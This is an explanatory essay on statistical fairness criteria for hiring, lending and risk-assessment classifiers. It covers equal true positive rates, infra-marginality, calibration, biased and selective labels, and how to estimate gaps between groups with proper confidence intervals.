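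Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. People at the margin, whose scores are close to the threshold, reveal what standard the decision maker applies. A true positive rate averages over everyone who is suitable, however far from the threshold, so it also depends on how each group's probabilities are spread.

To equalise the rates at 90%, the employer must accept 360 of the 500 northerners who each have an even chance of suiting the job, and about 180 of those 360 won't suit it. To equalise them at 64%, it must turn away about 143 southerners who each have a 90% chance of suiting the job.

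Even when two groups have equal base rates, applying the same cutoff to both can produce unequal true positive rates. Procaccia and de Raaij describe two groups in which half the people repay their loans. The probabilities of repayment are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first group and from 0.25 to 0.75 in the second. A bank that lends only to people with a probability above 0.75 would lend to 44% of the good borrowers in the first group and none in the second.

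In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) based their objection to every confusion-matrix criterion on infra-marginality. They argue that the usual legal and economic ideas of discrimination concern the margin, that is, whether the decision maker demands more of one group than of another. Differences in error rates reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. An outcome test, such as the one LinkedIn researchers developed for ranked lists, therefore focuses on people who were only just selected or had the same score.

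A longer version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), illustrates the objection with diabetes screening. Screening benefits a patient on average if their risk of diabetes exceeds the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, for example, doctors should screen everyone with a risk above 2%. Based on survey data on about 15,000 American adults, doctors using a recommended threshold of 1.5% would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%.

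Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the risk threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But they would then skip some Asian patients who would benefit from the test and screen some white patients who wouldn't. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the best total results violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Swapping the positive and negative labels turns false positive rates into false negative rates, so the result also applies to equal true positive rates.

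This is a serious objection when everyone agrees on the right threshold and the good and bad effects of the decision both fall on the person judged. Diabetes screening comes close to meeting these conditions, since doctors could in principle test everyone. Hiring and lending meet them less well. An employer's best threshold reflects what a bad hire costs the employer, and a rejected applicant has no reason to accept that threshold as the measure of fairness.

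Corbett-Davies and colleagues worry that lawmakers adopt the criteria without noticing these drawbacks. They cite a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

### Who decides how informative the score is

The objection takes the probabilities as given, but a probability of 0.5 is correct only relative to what the employer knows. Suppose a short work trial would show that, of the 500 northerners with a probability of 0.5, half have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The employer would then accept 750 northerners, including 675 of the 700 suitable ones. Their true positive rate would rise from 64% to 96% without changing the threshold.

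An employer can also lower a group's true positive rate by ignoring information. If it ignores whatever separates the strong southerners from the weak ones, every southerner gets a score of 0.5. That is below the hiring threshold of 0.6, so none gets the job, and the southerners' true positive rate falls from 90% to zero. The score is still calibrated, because half of the people who have it are suitable, and the threshold is still the same for everyone.

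Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same trick in banking. Suppose Black and white borrowers from the same postal district default equally often, but Black borrowers tend to live in districts with more defaults. A bank that scores people by district alone, ignoring income and credit history, has a calibrated score and can still use it to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including those it could have recognised as creditworthy. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A designer who forgets an important predictor can do similar harm without meaning to.

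Critics of error rates agree that information matters, but they doubt that an error-rate gap is a good way to detect a lack of it. Their data give this doubt some support. Corbett-Davies and Goel predicted rearrest for violent crime in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which is 50% for guessing. It was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. When they deliberately blurred the Black defendants' scores, the false positive rates became equal only after accuracy for Black defendants had fallen to 57%. Requiring equal error rates could therefore reward a designer for having less information, contrary to the incentive that Hardt and colleagues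 hoped to create.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from holding everyone to a single threshold. It proves that, for well-behaved data and within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less, both overall and within each group.

An auditor can best assess a gap in true positive rates by asking whether the decision maker could easily have learned more about the people just below the threshold. If so, a difference in how risk is distributed in the two groups is a poor excuse for the gap. The excuse is much stronger when nobody knows how to predict better, and closing the gap will then mean accepting less promising people from one group or rejecting more promising people from the other.

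### Two explanations for one set of numbers

An auditor may be unable to explain a gap even with unlimited data on decisions and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues proved this about their own criterion with the two lending scenarios mentioned earlier, one about language and the other about wealth. In both, the two groups are the same size, and about 88% of one and 12% of the other repay.

In the language scenario, the lender sees each applicant's financial record and the language they speak at home. The record is a number that averages +1 for people who will repay and −1 for people who won't, with the same random spread in both groups. The language reveals the applicant's group and counts as +1 or −1. The best prediction adds the two numbers. A lender who objects to profiling can use the record alone, and that score satisfies equalized odds.

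In the wealth scenario, the lender sees only the applicant's wealth, which is the best score because group membership adds no information. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender would have to adjust wealth by group, counting the same amount for less in the richer group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

By construction, the best score, the true label and the group have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios. If the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, it approves 98% of the good borrowers in one group and 50% in the other, whichever scenario holds. Any test that uses only scores, labels and groups must therefore give the same result for the lender in both scenarios.

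Adding the features to the data doesn't resolve this, because wealth could equal the sum of the other two numbers. The auditor has to know what the columns represent and which variables cause which. Someone who finds a large gap should therefore ask whether the features would still predict the outcome if they contained no information about the group.

Calibration doesn't distinguish the two lenders either. People with the same score repay equally often in both groups, even when the lender profiles them by language. Hardt and colleagues interpret calibration as a sign that a score makes the best predictive use of group membership, which is different from protecting anyone against discrimination.

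### Coins, rooms and people

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, call the conflict between calibration and equal error rates a core issue among practitioners. Some philosophers have tried to settle it by asking which criteria fairness requires. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness may require calibration but does not require equal true positive rates.

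Hedden argues by counterexample. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better. Suppose the coins then land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

| | Room A | Room B |
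|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Selection rate | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

Room B has a lower true positive rate because its coins all have close to even odds, which is another case of infra-marginality. The algorithm violates all of Hedden's eleven statistical criteria except calibration within groups. Since it is plainly fair to the people in both rooms, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. The argument for calibration is that, without it, the same score would be evidence of different things depending on a person's group.

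Hedden accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, and that a calibrated algorithm can still be unfair. His conclusion also applies only to predictions, not to the decisions people base on them, so an employer might have good reason to use a fair prediction differently for different groups.

The argument works within those limits, so a TPR gap should not be treated as proof of bias. It is less useful for judging an actual hiring system, because an applicant's score depends on what the employer chose to find out, whereas the coin's label contains everything anyone could know about the coin. The coins are also allocated at random. Twenty people can easily end up with an odd mixture, but with 20,000 in each room the rates would be almost identical, so a large, persistent gap between women and men needs some other explanation. A reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics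 Institute likewise concludes that the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the criteria may be necessary for some of them.

Other philosophers doubt that calibration is necessary. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't normally regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias when humans make hiring decisions, and that algorithms should not face a different standard. Its argument therefore leaves room in principle for correcting unequal false positive rates afterwards. Calibration also depends on which groups one checks. A score of 0.7 can be calibrated for women as a whole even if 80% of the older women and 60% of the younger women with that score are suitable. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them.

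If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that each coin in one room had a 10% chance of heads and each coin in the other a 30% chance, a calibrated algorithm would have to judge people by their room. This is an awkward consequence of Hedden's own view, but he leans towards accepting it and giving up the rule that algorithms must ignore group membership.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a comparison of errors other than equal true positive rates. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes her proposal as parity in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. As Hedden explains it, an algorithm should not be cautious with one group and lenient with another, so the relative weight of the two errors should be the same for both. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. Its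 errors tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white ones.

This captures much of what troubled people about COMPAS. But a classifier with error rates of 10% and 20% for men, and 20% and 40% for women, has the same ratio for both groups and still misses suitable women at twice the rate it misses suitable men. The infra-marginality objection also applies to the ratio, since it is 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in room B. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a possible sign of unfairness rather than proof of it, which avoids the counterexample.

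The dispute was still open in 2026. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) again describes COMPAS as fair by predictive parity and unfair by equalized odds. Procaccia and de Raaij observe that researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness without agreeing on one, and that this disagreement slows the adoption of fairer systems.

### Changing the criteria so that they fit

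Some philosophers have altered the criteria instead of choosing between them. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker version of calibration that every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), Beigang proposes using statistical matching to change which people are compared. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, explain this kind of matching as building data sets in which the compared groups have similar characteristics. It is unrelated to deciding whether two records or faces belong together. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang argues that versions of equalized odds and predictive parity modified in this way no longer conflict.

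Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of people with a trade certificate and 10% of people without one are suited to a job, whatever their gender. Of 600 men, 300 have the certificate, and of 600 women, 100 do, so the base rates are 40% for men and 20% for women. An employer that hires everyone with a certificate has a precision of 70% in both groups, but it hires 210 of the 240 suitable men (88%) and 70 of the 120 suitable women (58%).

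Pairing as many women as possible with men of the same certificate status gives 100 pairs with certificates and 300 without. In this matched sample, 100 of the 400 women and 100 of the 400 men suit the job, so the base rates are equal and the theorems no longer apply. The employer finds 70 of the 100 suitable women and 70 of the 100 suitable men, its false positive rate is 10% for both, and its precision is still 70%.

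The employer has not changed any decisions, and it still misses 42% of suitable women and only 12% of suitable men. Matching on the certificate is reasonable if the certificate is fair to require. If women had less chance to earn one, or if the employer could identify suitable workers without it, the matched comparison hides a problem that is visible in the ordinary true positive rates.

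## Deciding what counts as a true match

Calculating a true positive rate means dividing by the number of true matches, so someone has to decide which matches are true. Hardt and colleagues assume this has been decided, since their method starts from data that include each person's true outcome. An employer seldom has such data and may only have a record of whom its recruiters shortlisted. If the recruiters overlooked suitable women more often than suitable men, a model can have equal true positive rates for women and men on that record, but a large gap between the rates for all the women and men who suit the job.

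### How far to trust each kind of label

The sources below run from the most reliable to the least.

| Source of the label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Whether two records or photographs belong to one person | Clerical errors |
| Later performance | What happened after a positive decision, such as repayment or sales | Missing for everyone who was turned away |
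| Expert judgement | The opinion of someone who examined the case | The expert's prejudices and limited information |
| Recruiter clicks and past hires | What a busy person did at the time | Mixes suitability with attention, habit and what the system displayed |

A manager's performance rating is a judgement, though it looks like a measure of later performance. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe a company that trains a hiring model to predict such ratings and then checks its fairness against the same ratings. Research has repeatedly found performance reviews to be discriminatory, so the check has the same bias it is meant to detect.

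Measured results can also mislead, because the decision maker often influences them. In another example from Fawkes and colleagues, a bank approves loans fairly but charges some groups higher interest, which makes those borrowers more likely to default. An employer that gives women less training will record weaker results for them.

The table ranks labels by how reliable they are where they exist, but coverage also matters for a true positive rate. A panel of experts can assess rejected applicants, whereas sales figures exist only for the people hired, so the panel may be the better source despite its lower rank.

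### When recruiters overlook suitable women

In the running example, 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women suit the job. Suppose the recruiters recognise all 400 of these men but only 100 of the women. A model trained on their labels accepts 320 of the 400 men and 80 of the 100 women labelled suitable. It also accepts 60 women whom the recruiters labelled unsuitable for the job, 20 of whom do suit it.

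| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled suitable | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, accepted | 320 | 80 |
| Measured true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Suitable but overlooked by recruiters | 0 | 100 |
| Of these, accepted | 0 | 20 |
| Real true positive rate | 320/400 = 80% | 100/200 = 50% |

The model passes the test but misses half of the suitable women. The 20 overlooked women it did find also count as false positives under these labels, so an engineer trying to improve its precision would have a reason to remove them.

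If recruiters overlook a share v of a group's suitable people, then

real TPR = (1 − v) × TPR among the labelled + v × TPR among the overlooked

Here that is half of 80% plus half of 20%. The measured rate is right only if the model finds the overlooked women as easily as those the recruiters recognised. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, prove an equivalent condition for tools that predict reoffending. They think it unlikely that such a tool would find hidden reoffenders more easily than recorded ones. The same applies to hiring, since a model that imitates recruiters will tend to miss the people they missed.

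Undeserved positive labels distort the rate less obviously. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that, under several common models of biased data, the measured rate is a weighted average of the true and false positive rates. Suppose a fifth of the men labelled suitable are really unsuitable, and the model accepts 80% of suitable men and 10% of unsuitable ones. The men's measured rate is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%. If the women's labels are correct and their rate is also 66%, the groups appear equal, because the undeserved labels hide a gap of 14 percentage points in the men's favour.

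### Outcomes nobody observes

Researchers call labels selective when a decision determines whose outcome becomes known. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the people it refused a loan would have repaid. Medical researchers have long called the same problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients who already seem ill, so a study of those patients gives a wrong estimate of how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone else.

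The original classifier in the running example accepted 380 men, 320 of them suitable, and 200 women, 120 of them suitable. After a year the employer knows how these 580 people performed and can calculate precision for each group. But it can't calculate either true positive rate, because it doesn't know that it turned away 80 suitable men and 80 suitable women. If it counts everyone it rejected as unsuitable, both rates come out at 100%.

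Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions helps only to the extent that the predictions are right. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the measured rate is then the real rate multiplied by κ, the group's actual number of positives divided by its number of positives in the completed data. If the employer's predictions count 40 suitable people among the rejected men and 20 among the rejected women, when there are really 80 in each group, κ is above 1 for both groups and both measured rates are too high.

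| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Real true positive rate | 320/400 = 80% | 120/200 = 60% |
| κ | 400/360 = 1.11 | 200/140 = 1.43 |
| Measured true positive rate | 320/360 = 89% | 120/140 = 86% |

The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 3. The women's rate rises more because the predictions miss a larger share of the women the employer should have hired.

Testing a new model on past hires has the same problem. If earlier recruiters hired only women with degrees from famous universities, the new model can recognise every successful woman in the data and still reject all the suitable women who studied elsewhere. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that, in general, such tests measure a model's errors only among people whom earlier decisions let through.

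Some people never reach the decision stage. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm that women know not to apply to. If it treats its few female applicants well, a comparison limited to applicants would make it look fair. An auditor therefore has to choose whether to compare only the firm's applicants or everyone who could do the work.

These gaps in the data also matter for legal compliance. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that assessments based only on observed outcomes may be wrong.

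### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can be complete and accurate but record something other than what a tool is meant to predict. Risk assessment tools in criminal justice are meant to predict reoffending, but their data record rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues cite American surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. A tool with equal error rates across racial groups for rearrest could therefore have unequal error rates for reoffending.

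In job matching, a recruiter's click shows that a profile attracted attention, and a member's click on a vacancy shows interest. Neither shows that the person would do the job well. Suppose a website counts a vacancy as a true match when the member clicks on it, and many women who could do engineering work have learned to ignore engineering jobs. The site can recommend 80% of the vacancies that women would click on and 80% of those that men would click on, while showing engineering jobs to hardly any of these women.

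The site needs a different label, such as whether applicants pass a skills test, even if it can get that label for far fewer people. Collecting more clicks, or recording them more carefully, wouldn't help. Clicks are a less serious compromise for a film recommendation site, because they indicate interest, which is close to what the site is trying to predict.

### How equal opportunity can repair biased labels

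The criterion can still be useful when labels are biased. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) identify conditions under which requiring equal true positive rates on biased training data produces the classifier that is most accurate in the real world.

They assume an advantaged group with correct data and a disadvantaged group with damaged data. Each group has a best possible classifier. The two classifiers accept the same share of their groups and are wrong with the same probability, η, for everybody, so the groups have equal base rates. The damage takes two forms:

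- Under-representation removes people from the disadvantaged group's data. An actual positive stays with probability β₊ and an actual negative with probability β₋.
- Labelling bias then turns each remaining positive into a negative with probability ν.

Both kinds of damage are random, in the sense that they depend only on a person's group and true label.

Suppose that 3,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the best classifier accepts half of each group and misclassifies about 20% of people. It accepts 1,200 of the 1,500 suitable men and 400 of the 500 suitable women, or 80% of each. Recruiters then overlook a random half of the suitable women, who are labelled unsuitable. Only 200 of the 500 women the best classifier accepts are now labelled suitable, so a learner that only minimises errors on the labels will reject every woman.

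| Rule | Errors on men's labels | Errors on women's labels | Total | TPR on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier for both groups | 600 | 350 | 950 | 80% and 80% |
| Best classifier for men, reject all women | 600 | 250 | 850 | 80% and 0% |
| Reject everyone | 1,500 | 250 | 1,750 | 0% and 0% |

Requiring equal true positive rates rules out the second row. To keep rejecting all women, the learner would have to reject all men too, which would add too many errors. The best classifier passes because women are overlooked at random, which removes the same proportion of those it accepts as of those it rejects, so its measured rate for women is still 80% (200/250).

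Blum and Stangl prove that the learner recovers the best classifier if both of these conditions hold, where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first expression is negative, rejecting everyone gives fewer errors on the biased data than the best classifier, and so does accepting everyone if the second is negative. When the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, both conditions hold however severe the bias, as long as some of the group's positives keep their labels. But the first expression is −0.1 if half the applicants are women, the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time, and recruiters overlook half of the suitable women. In that case the learner satisfies equal opportunity by hiring nobody.

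Other remedies work in fewer cases in this model. Equalized odds can't repair labelling bias, because the best classifier accepts overlooked women, who then count as false positives. Giving more weight to the women labelled positive can correct either kind of damage alone, but not always both. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, although Sharma and Deshpande later derived conditions under which it recovers the best classifier.

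Sharma and Deshpande show that the two conditions above are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to cases where the best classifier's chance of error varies from person to person, up to a limit, and to more general data in which the best classifier is fair and robust. The original theorem doesn't apply to the running example because the example's base rates differ.

### How it can preserve or worsen the bias

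The assumption that recruiters overlook women at random is the hardest to believe. Suppose instead that the 250 women they overlook are all among the 400 suitable women whom the best classifier accepts, perhaps because the recruiters distrust women with unusually strong records. Of the women labeled suitable, the classifier now accepts 150 and rejects 100, so its measured rate for women falls to 60%, while its real rate is still 80%. The classifier fails the test even though it is fair, and an employer that adjusts it to close the measured gap will create a real gap.

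In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) construct an example in which equal opportunity harms one group without helping the other. Group A has 400 people, all correctly labelled. Group B has 600, and a quarter of their labels are wrong, with errors in both directions. The same rule, based on two yes-or-no features, must apply to both groups. The most accurate rule on these labels finds all the actual positives in group A and two-thirds of those in group B. Requiring equal true positive rates on the labels leads to a rule that appears to find half the positives in each group, but it actually finds half of group A's and still two-thirds of group B's. In experiments on real data sets, Wang, Liu and Levy found that imposing the criterion without allowing for wrong labels could produce classifiers that couldn't distinguish positives from negatives at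 all.

More recent experiments show how quickly uncorrected bias in training labels widens a gap. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. In a data set on American incomes, the TPR gap between men and women grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. In a chest X-ray data set, it grew from 1 to 9 points. The average gap widened in seven of the eight comparisons, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether usually made much less difference.

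The damage was greatest where the other features revealed a person's group. A model that can infer gender from occupation and working hours can learn to predict "no" specifically for women, whereas a model without such clues spreads the effect of the bad labels over both groups. The label changes were random, as in Blum and Stangl's theory, and the models had no fairness requirement, so the experiments show the kind of harm that equal opportunity might repair and don't show that the criterion fails.

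*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a lending simulation to separate two reasons why men and women might have different recorded rates of repayment. Past discrimination may have made one group less able to repay, or the records may understate that group's repayment. A bank can't tell from its data alone which kind of bias it has. For the second kind, only two of the techniques the paper compared were effective: leaving gender out of the model, and adjusting decisions afterwards to equalise selection rates. So where an employer or lender has good reason to think that the groups are equally qualified and the records are wrong, demographic parity may be the safer choice.

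### Obtaining better labels

The most direct way to learn about missed matches is to try some of the people the system would reject. In the original running example, 80 of the 800 rejected women suit the job. If the employer gives a work trial to 100 of them at random, it can expect about 10 to succeed, which suggests 80 missed matches and a true positive rate of 120/200, or 60%. The estimate is rough because there are so few successes, and the real rate could plausibly lie between just under half and about three-quarters. Trials also cost money, and random selection is hard to defend when a bad decision can do serious harm, as in lending or bail.

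A firm can explore more selectively. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. It compared an ordinary model, which picks the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, with one that gives extra credit to applicants whose chances are more uncertain.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
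|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model more than doubled both of the recruiters' figures. But it can't replace random trials for measurement, because the uncertain cases it selects don't represent everyone who was rejected. The label is also whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so any bias in the interviews remains. For a small group of hires, Li and colleagues could check job ratings and promotions. These were more closely related to both models' scores than to the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters.

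Li and colleagues had to estimate these hiring rates because they knew the outcomes only for people the company had interviewed. One method gives more weight to interviewed applicants who resemble those the recruiters passed over. It assumes that, among applicants with similar résumés, those the recruiters chose were as likely to succeed as those they passed over. This is plausible here because the recruiters saw little except the résumé, but it would fail if they had also spoken to the applicants. Weighting also cannot estimate the hiring rate for a kind of applicant the company never interviews.

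Another method uses differences between recruiters. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were more lenient than others. Comparing the applicants they selected for interviews shows how borderline applicants perform, without a new experiment. Li and colleagues found that applicants selected by strict recruiters did no better than those selected by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters weren't spotting hidden talent.

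Expert relabelling avoids the wait for outcomes. The employer draws a random sample from each group, including rejected applicants, removes names and other signs of gender or race, and asks several experts to judge each case independently. The experts need more time than recruiters may usually spend. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. Career breaks and hobbies can still reveal gender, and experts who don't know an applicant's gender may undervalue experience that is more common among women. Relabelling is therefore better at correcting careless or openly prejudiced labels than at correcting a mistaken idea of the job's requirements that the experts share.

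When better labels are unavailable, an auditor can calculate what the measured rates would mean under different assumptions about the labelling errors. Fogliato and colleagues derive limits of this kind. In the example of the overlooked women, let h be the number of suitable women whom the recruiters missed. The real true positive rate is lowest if the model rejected all of them, which gives 80/(100 + h). It is highest if the model accepted as many of them as possible, which is at most 60 because the recruiters labelled only 60 of the accepted women unsuitable. With h = 100, the rate must lie between 40% and 70%, below the men's 80%. More generally, if the recruiters overlooked more than 75 suitable women, the model's true positive rate must be lower for women than for men. If they overlooked fewer, the result depends on which women they overlooked.

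Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. They assumed that enough white reoffenders had escaped arrest to make the true reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. Under most ways of distributing these hidden reoffenders, the racial disparities in error rates were larger than ProPublica had reported. This weakens the argument that the disparities merely reflect different base rates, although the calculation also assumes that the records for Black defendants are correct.

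The limits are often too wide to show whether a classifier passes the test. Fawkes and colleagues took a classifier built to satisfy equalized odds and allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing from the data. Its real violation of equalized odds could then be as large as mathematically possible. To narrow the limits, an auditor has to make and defend further assumptions, such as that recruiters miss men and women at similar rates.

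A developer can also create test cases with known answers. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, simulated job candidates whose quality followed objective criteria, then added discrimination by employers and self-censorship by candidates. They trained five standard algorithms on the biased data and checked whether each could still find the best candidates. Audits of real systems use synthetic résumés and artificially garbled records for the same purpose. The answers are certain, but the tests cover only the cases the designer thought to include. For instance, if the simulated recruiters overlook women at random, the test will make equal opportunity look more effective than it would be with recruiters who overlook women with career breaks.

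## Measuring true match rates by group

Once an employer has labels it is willing to rely on, calculating each group's true positive rate takes a single division. Judging the gap between two rates is harder, because a test on a few dozen true matches can easily show a large gap by chance or miss a real one. An auditor can take these steps in order:

1. Fix the threshold and the population before looking at any results. The threshold should be the one the system uses in practice, and the population should be the people or pairs it decides about, such as everyone who applied for a certain job this year.
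2. Collect true matches from each group, including those the system rejected.
3. For each group, divide the number of true matches the system accepted by the total.
4. Report both rates and the gap between them, with an interval for the gap.
5. Repeat the calculation at other thresholds.

A true positive rate depends only on the actual positives within one group, so an auditor can collect as many true matches from a small group as from a large one, as long as the choice within each group is random. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built a chest X-ray test set this way in *meval*, a toolbox for checking medical models. They drew 35 positive cases of each label from each of five racial groups, or all available cases if a group had fewer. An auditor can't use such a sample to estimate selection rates or precision, because it changes the base rates.

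### How many true matches are enough

In the running example, the classifier accepts 320 of 400 suitable men and 120 of 200 suitable women. If these are random samples of all the suitable men and women, the usual 95% interval for the gap is

gap ± 1.96 × √[TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₂(1 − TPR₂)/n₂]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of true matches in the two groups. Intervals calculated this way contain the real gap in about 95% of large samples.

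| Suitable men | Suitable women | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 20 points | 12 to 28 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 points | −5 to 45 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 20 points | 13 to 27 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 20 points | 16 to 24 |

With 400 true matches in one group and 200 in the other, the margin of error on the gap in true positive rates is about 8 points, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With only 40 and 20 true matches, the margin is about 25 points and the interval includes zero. The smaller audit's results are consistent with equal rates but also with a gap of 40 points, so it would be wrong to report that the classifier passed.

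Including ten times as many men barely narrows the confidence interval for the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, because most of the uncertainty comes from the women's rate. Adding unsuitable applicants doesn't narrow it at all, because true positive rates are calculated only from suitable ones. For the same reason, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) found wider intervals for equal opportunity than for selection rates on the same data.

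Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between true positive rates of 80% and 75%, an auditor needs about 1,100 true matches in each group. If 20% of women are true matches, the auditor needs labels for about 5,500 women.

The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier accepts all five of a group's true matches, the formula gives no uncertainty for the estimated rate of 100%. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for true positive rates, runs from 57% to 100% in this case.

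Ferrara and colleagues show that the usual method can fail badly. One subgroup in their data on American incomes had only two members, yet the usual interval for its gap in selection rates ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which looks extremely precise. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data, gave the same interval because every resample of the subgroup drew on the same two people. A Bayesian method that initially treated all rates as equally plausible gave −19 to +49 points. Ferrara and colleagues use this method whenever any of the four counts behind a gap is below 30. For true positive rates, those counts are the accepted and missed true matches in each of the two groups.

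### Small groups and intersections

A classifier may serve Black women much worse than it serves women in general or Black people in general, so an audit that checks one characteristic at a time can miss the problem. But each added characteristic divides the true matches into smaller groups. If 20 of the 200 suitable women are Black and the classifier accepts 12 of those 20, the 95% Wilson interval for their true positive rate runs from 39% to 78%.

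Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups from six characteristics. Three of these have two values each, gender has three, ethnic background has nine and nationality has twelve. In a test set of 100,000 people, the average subgroup would have 39 people and, at a base rate of 20%, about eight true matches.

Some groups are too small for a test to detect any disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that when a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, even rejecting every member of a group is not statistically significant unless the group has at least 35 members. The same calculation applies to true positive rates, counting true matches instead of people. A matcher that finds 10% of true matches overall could miss all 30 true matches in a small group without failing the test.

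One proposed solution multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy results from small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people an audit should protect. If the tolerance is one percentage point, a model passes for any group that makes up less than 1% of the population, however badly it performs for that group. Collecting more data on a group can also make an unchanged model fail a test it had passed.

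An auditor can test whether every group reaches a minimum true positive rate, rather than whether the rates are equal, and decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the minimum is 65%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for the 200 suitable women lies between about 54% and 66%. An auditor who presumes the classifier fair would pass it, because the rate could be above 65%, while one who presumes it unfair would fail it, because the rate could be lower. The presumption of fairness is very lenient when data are scarce. With 12 of 20 suitable Black women accepted, the classifier would pass even if the minimum were 75%. Presuming unfairness gives the employer a reason to collect more data, and seems the better choice where a missed match does serious harm.

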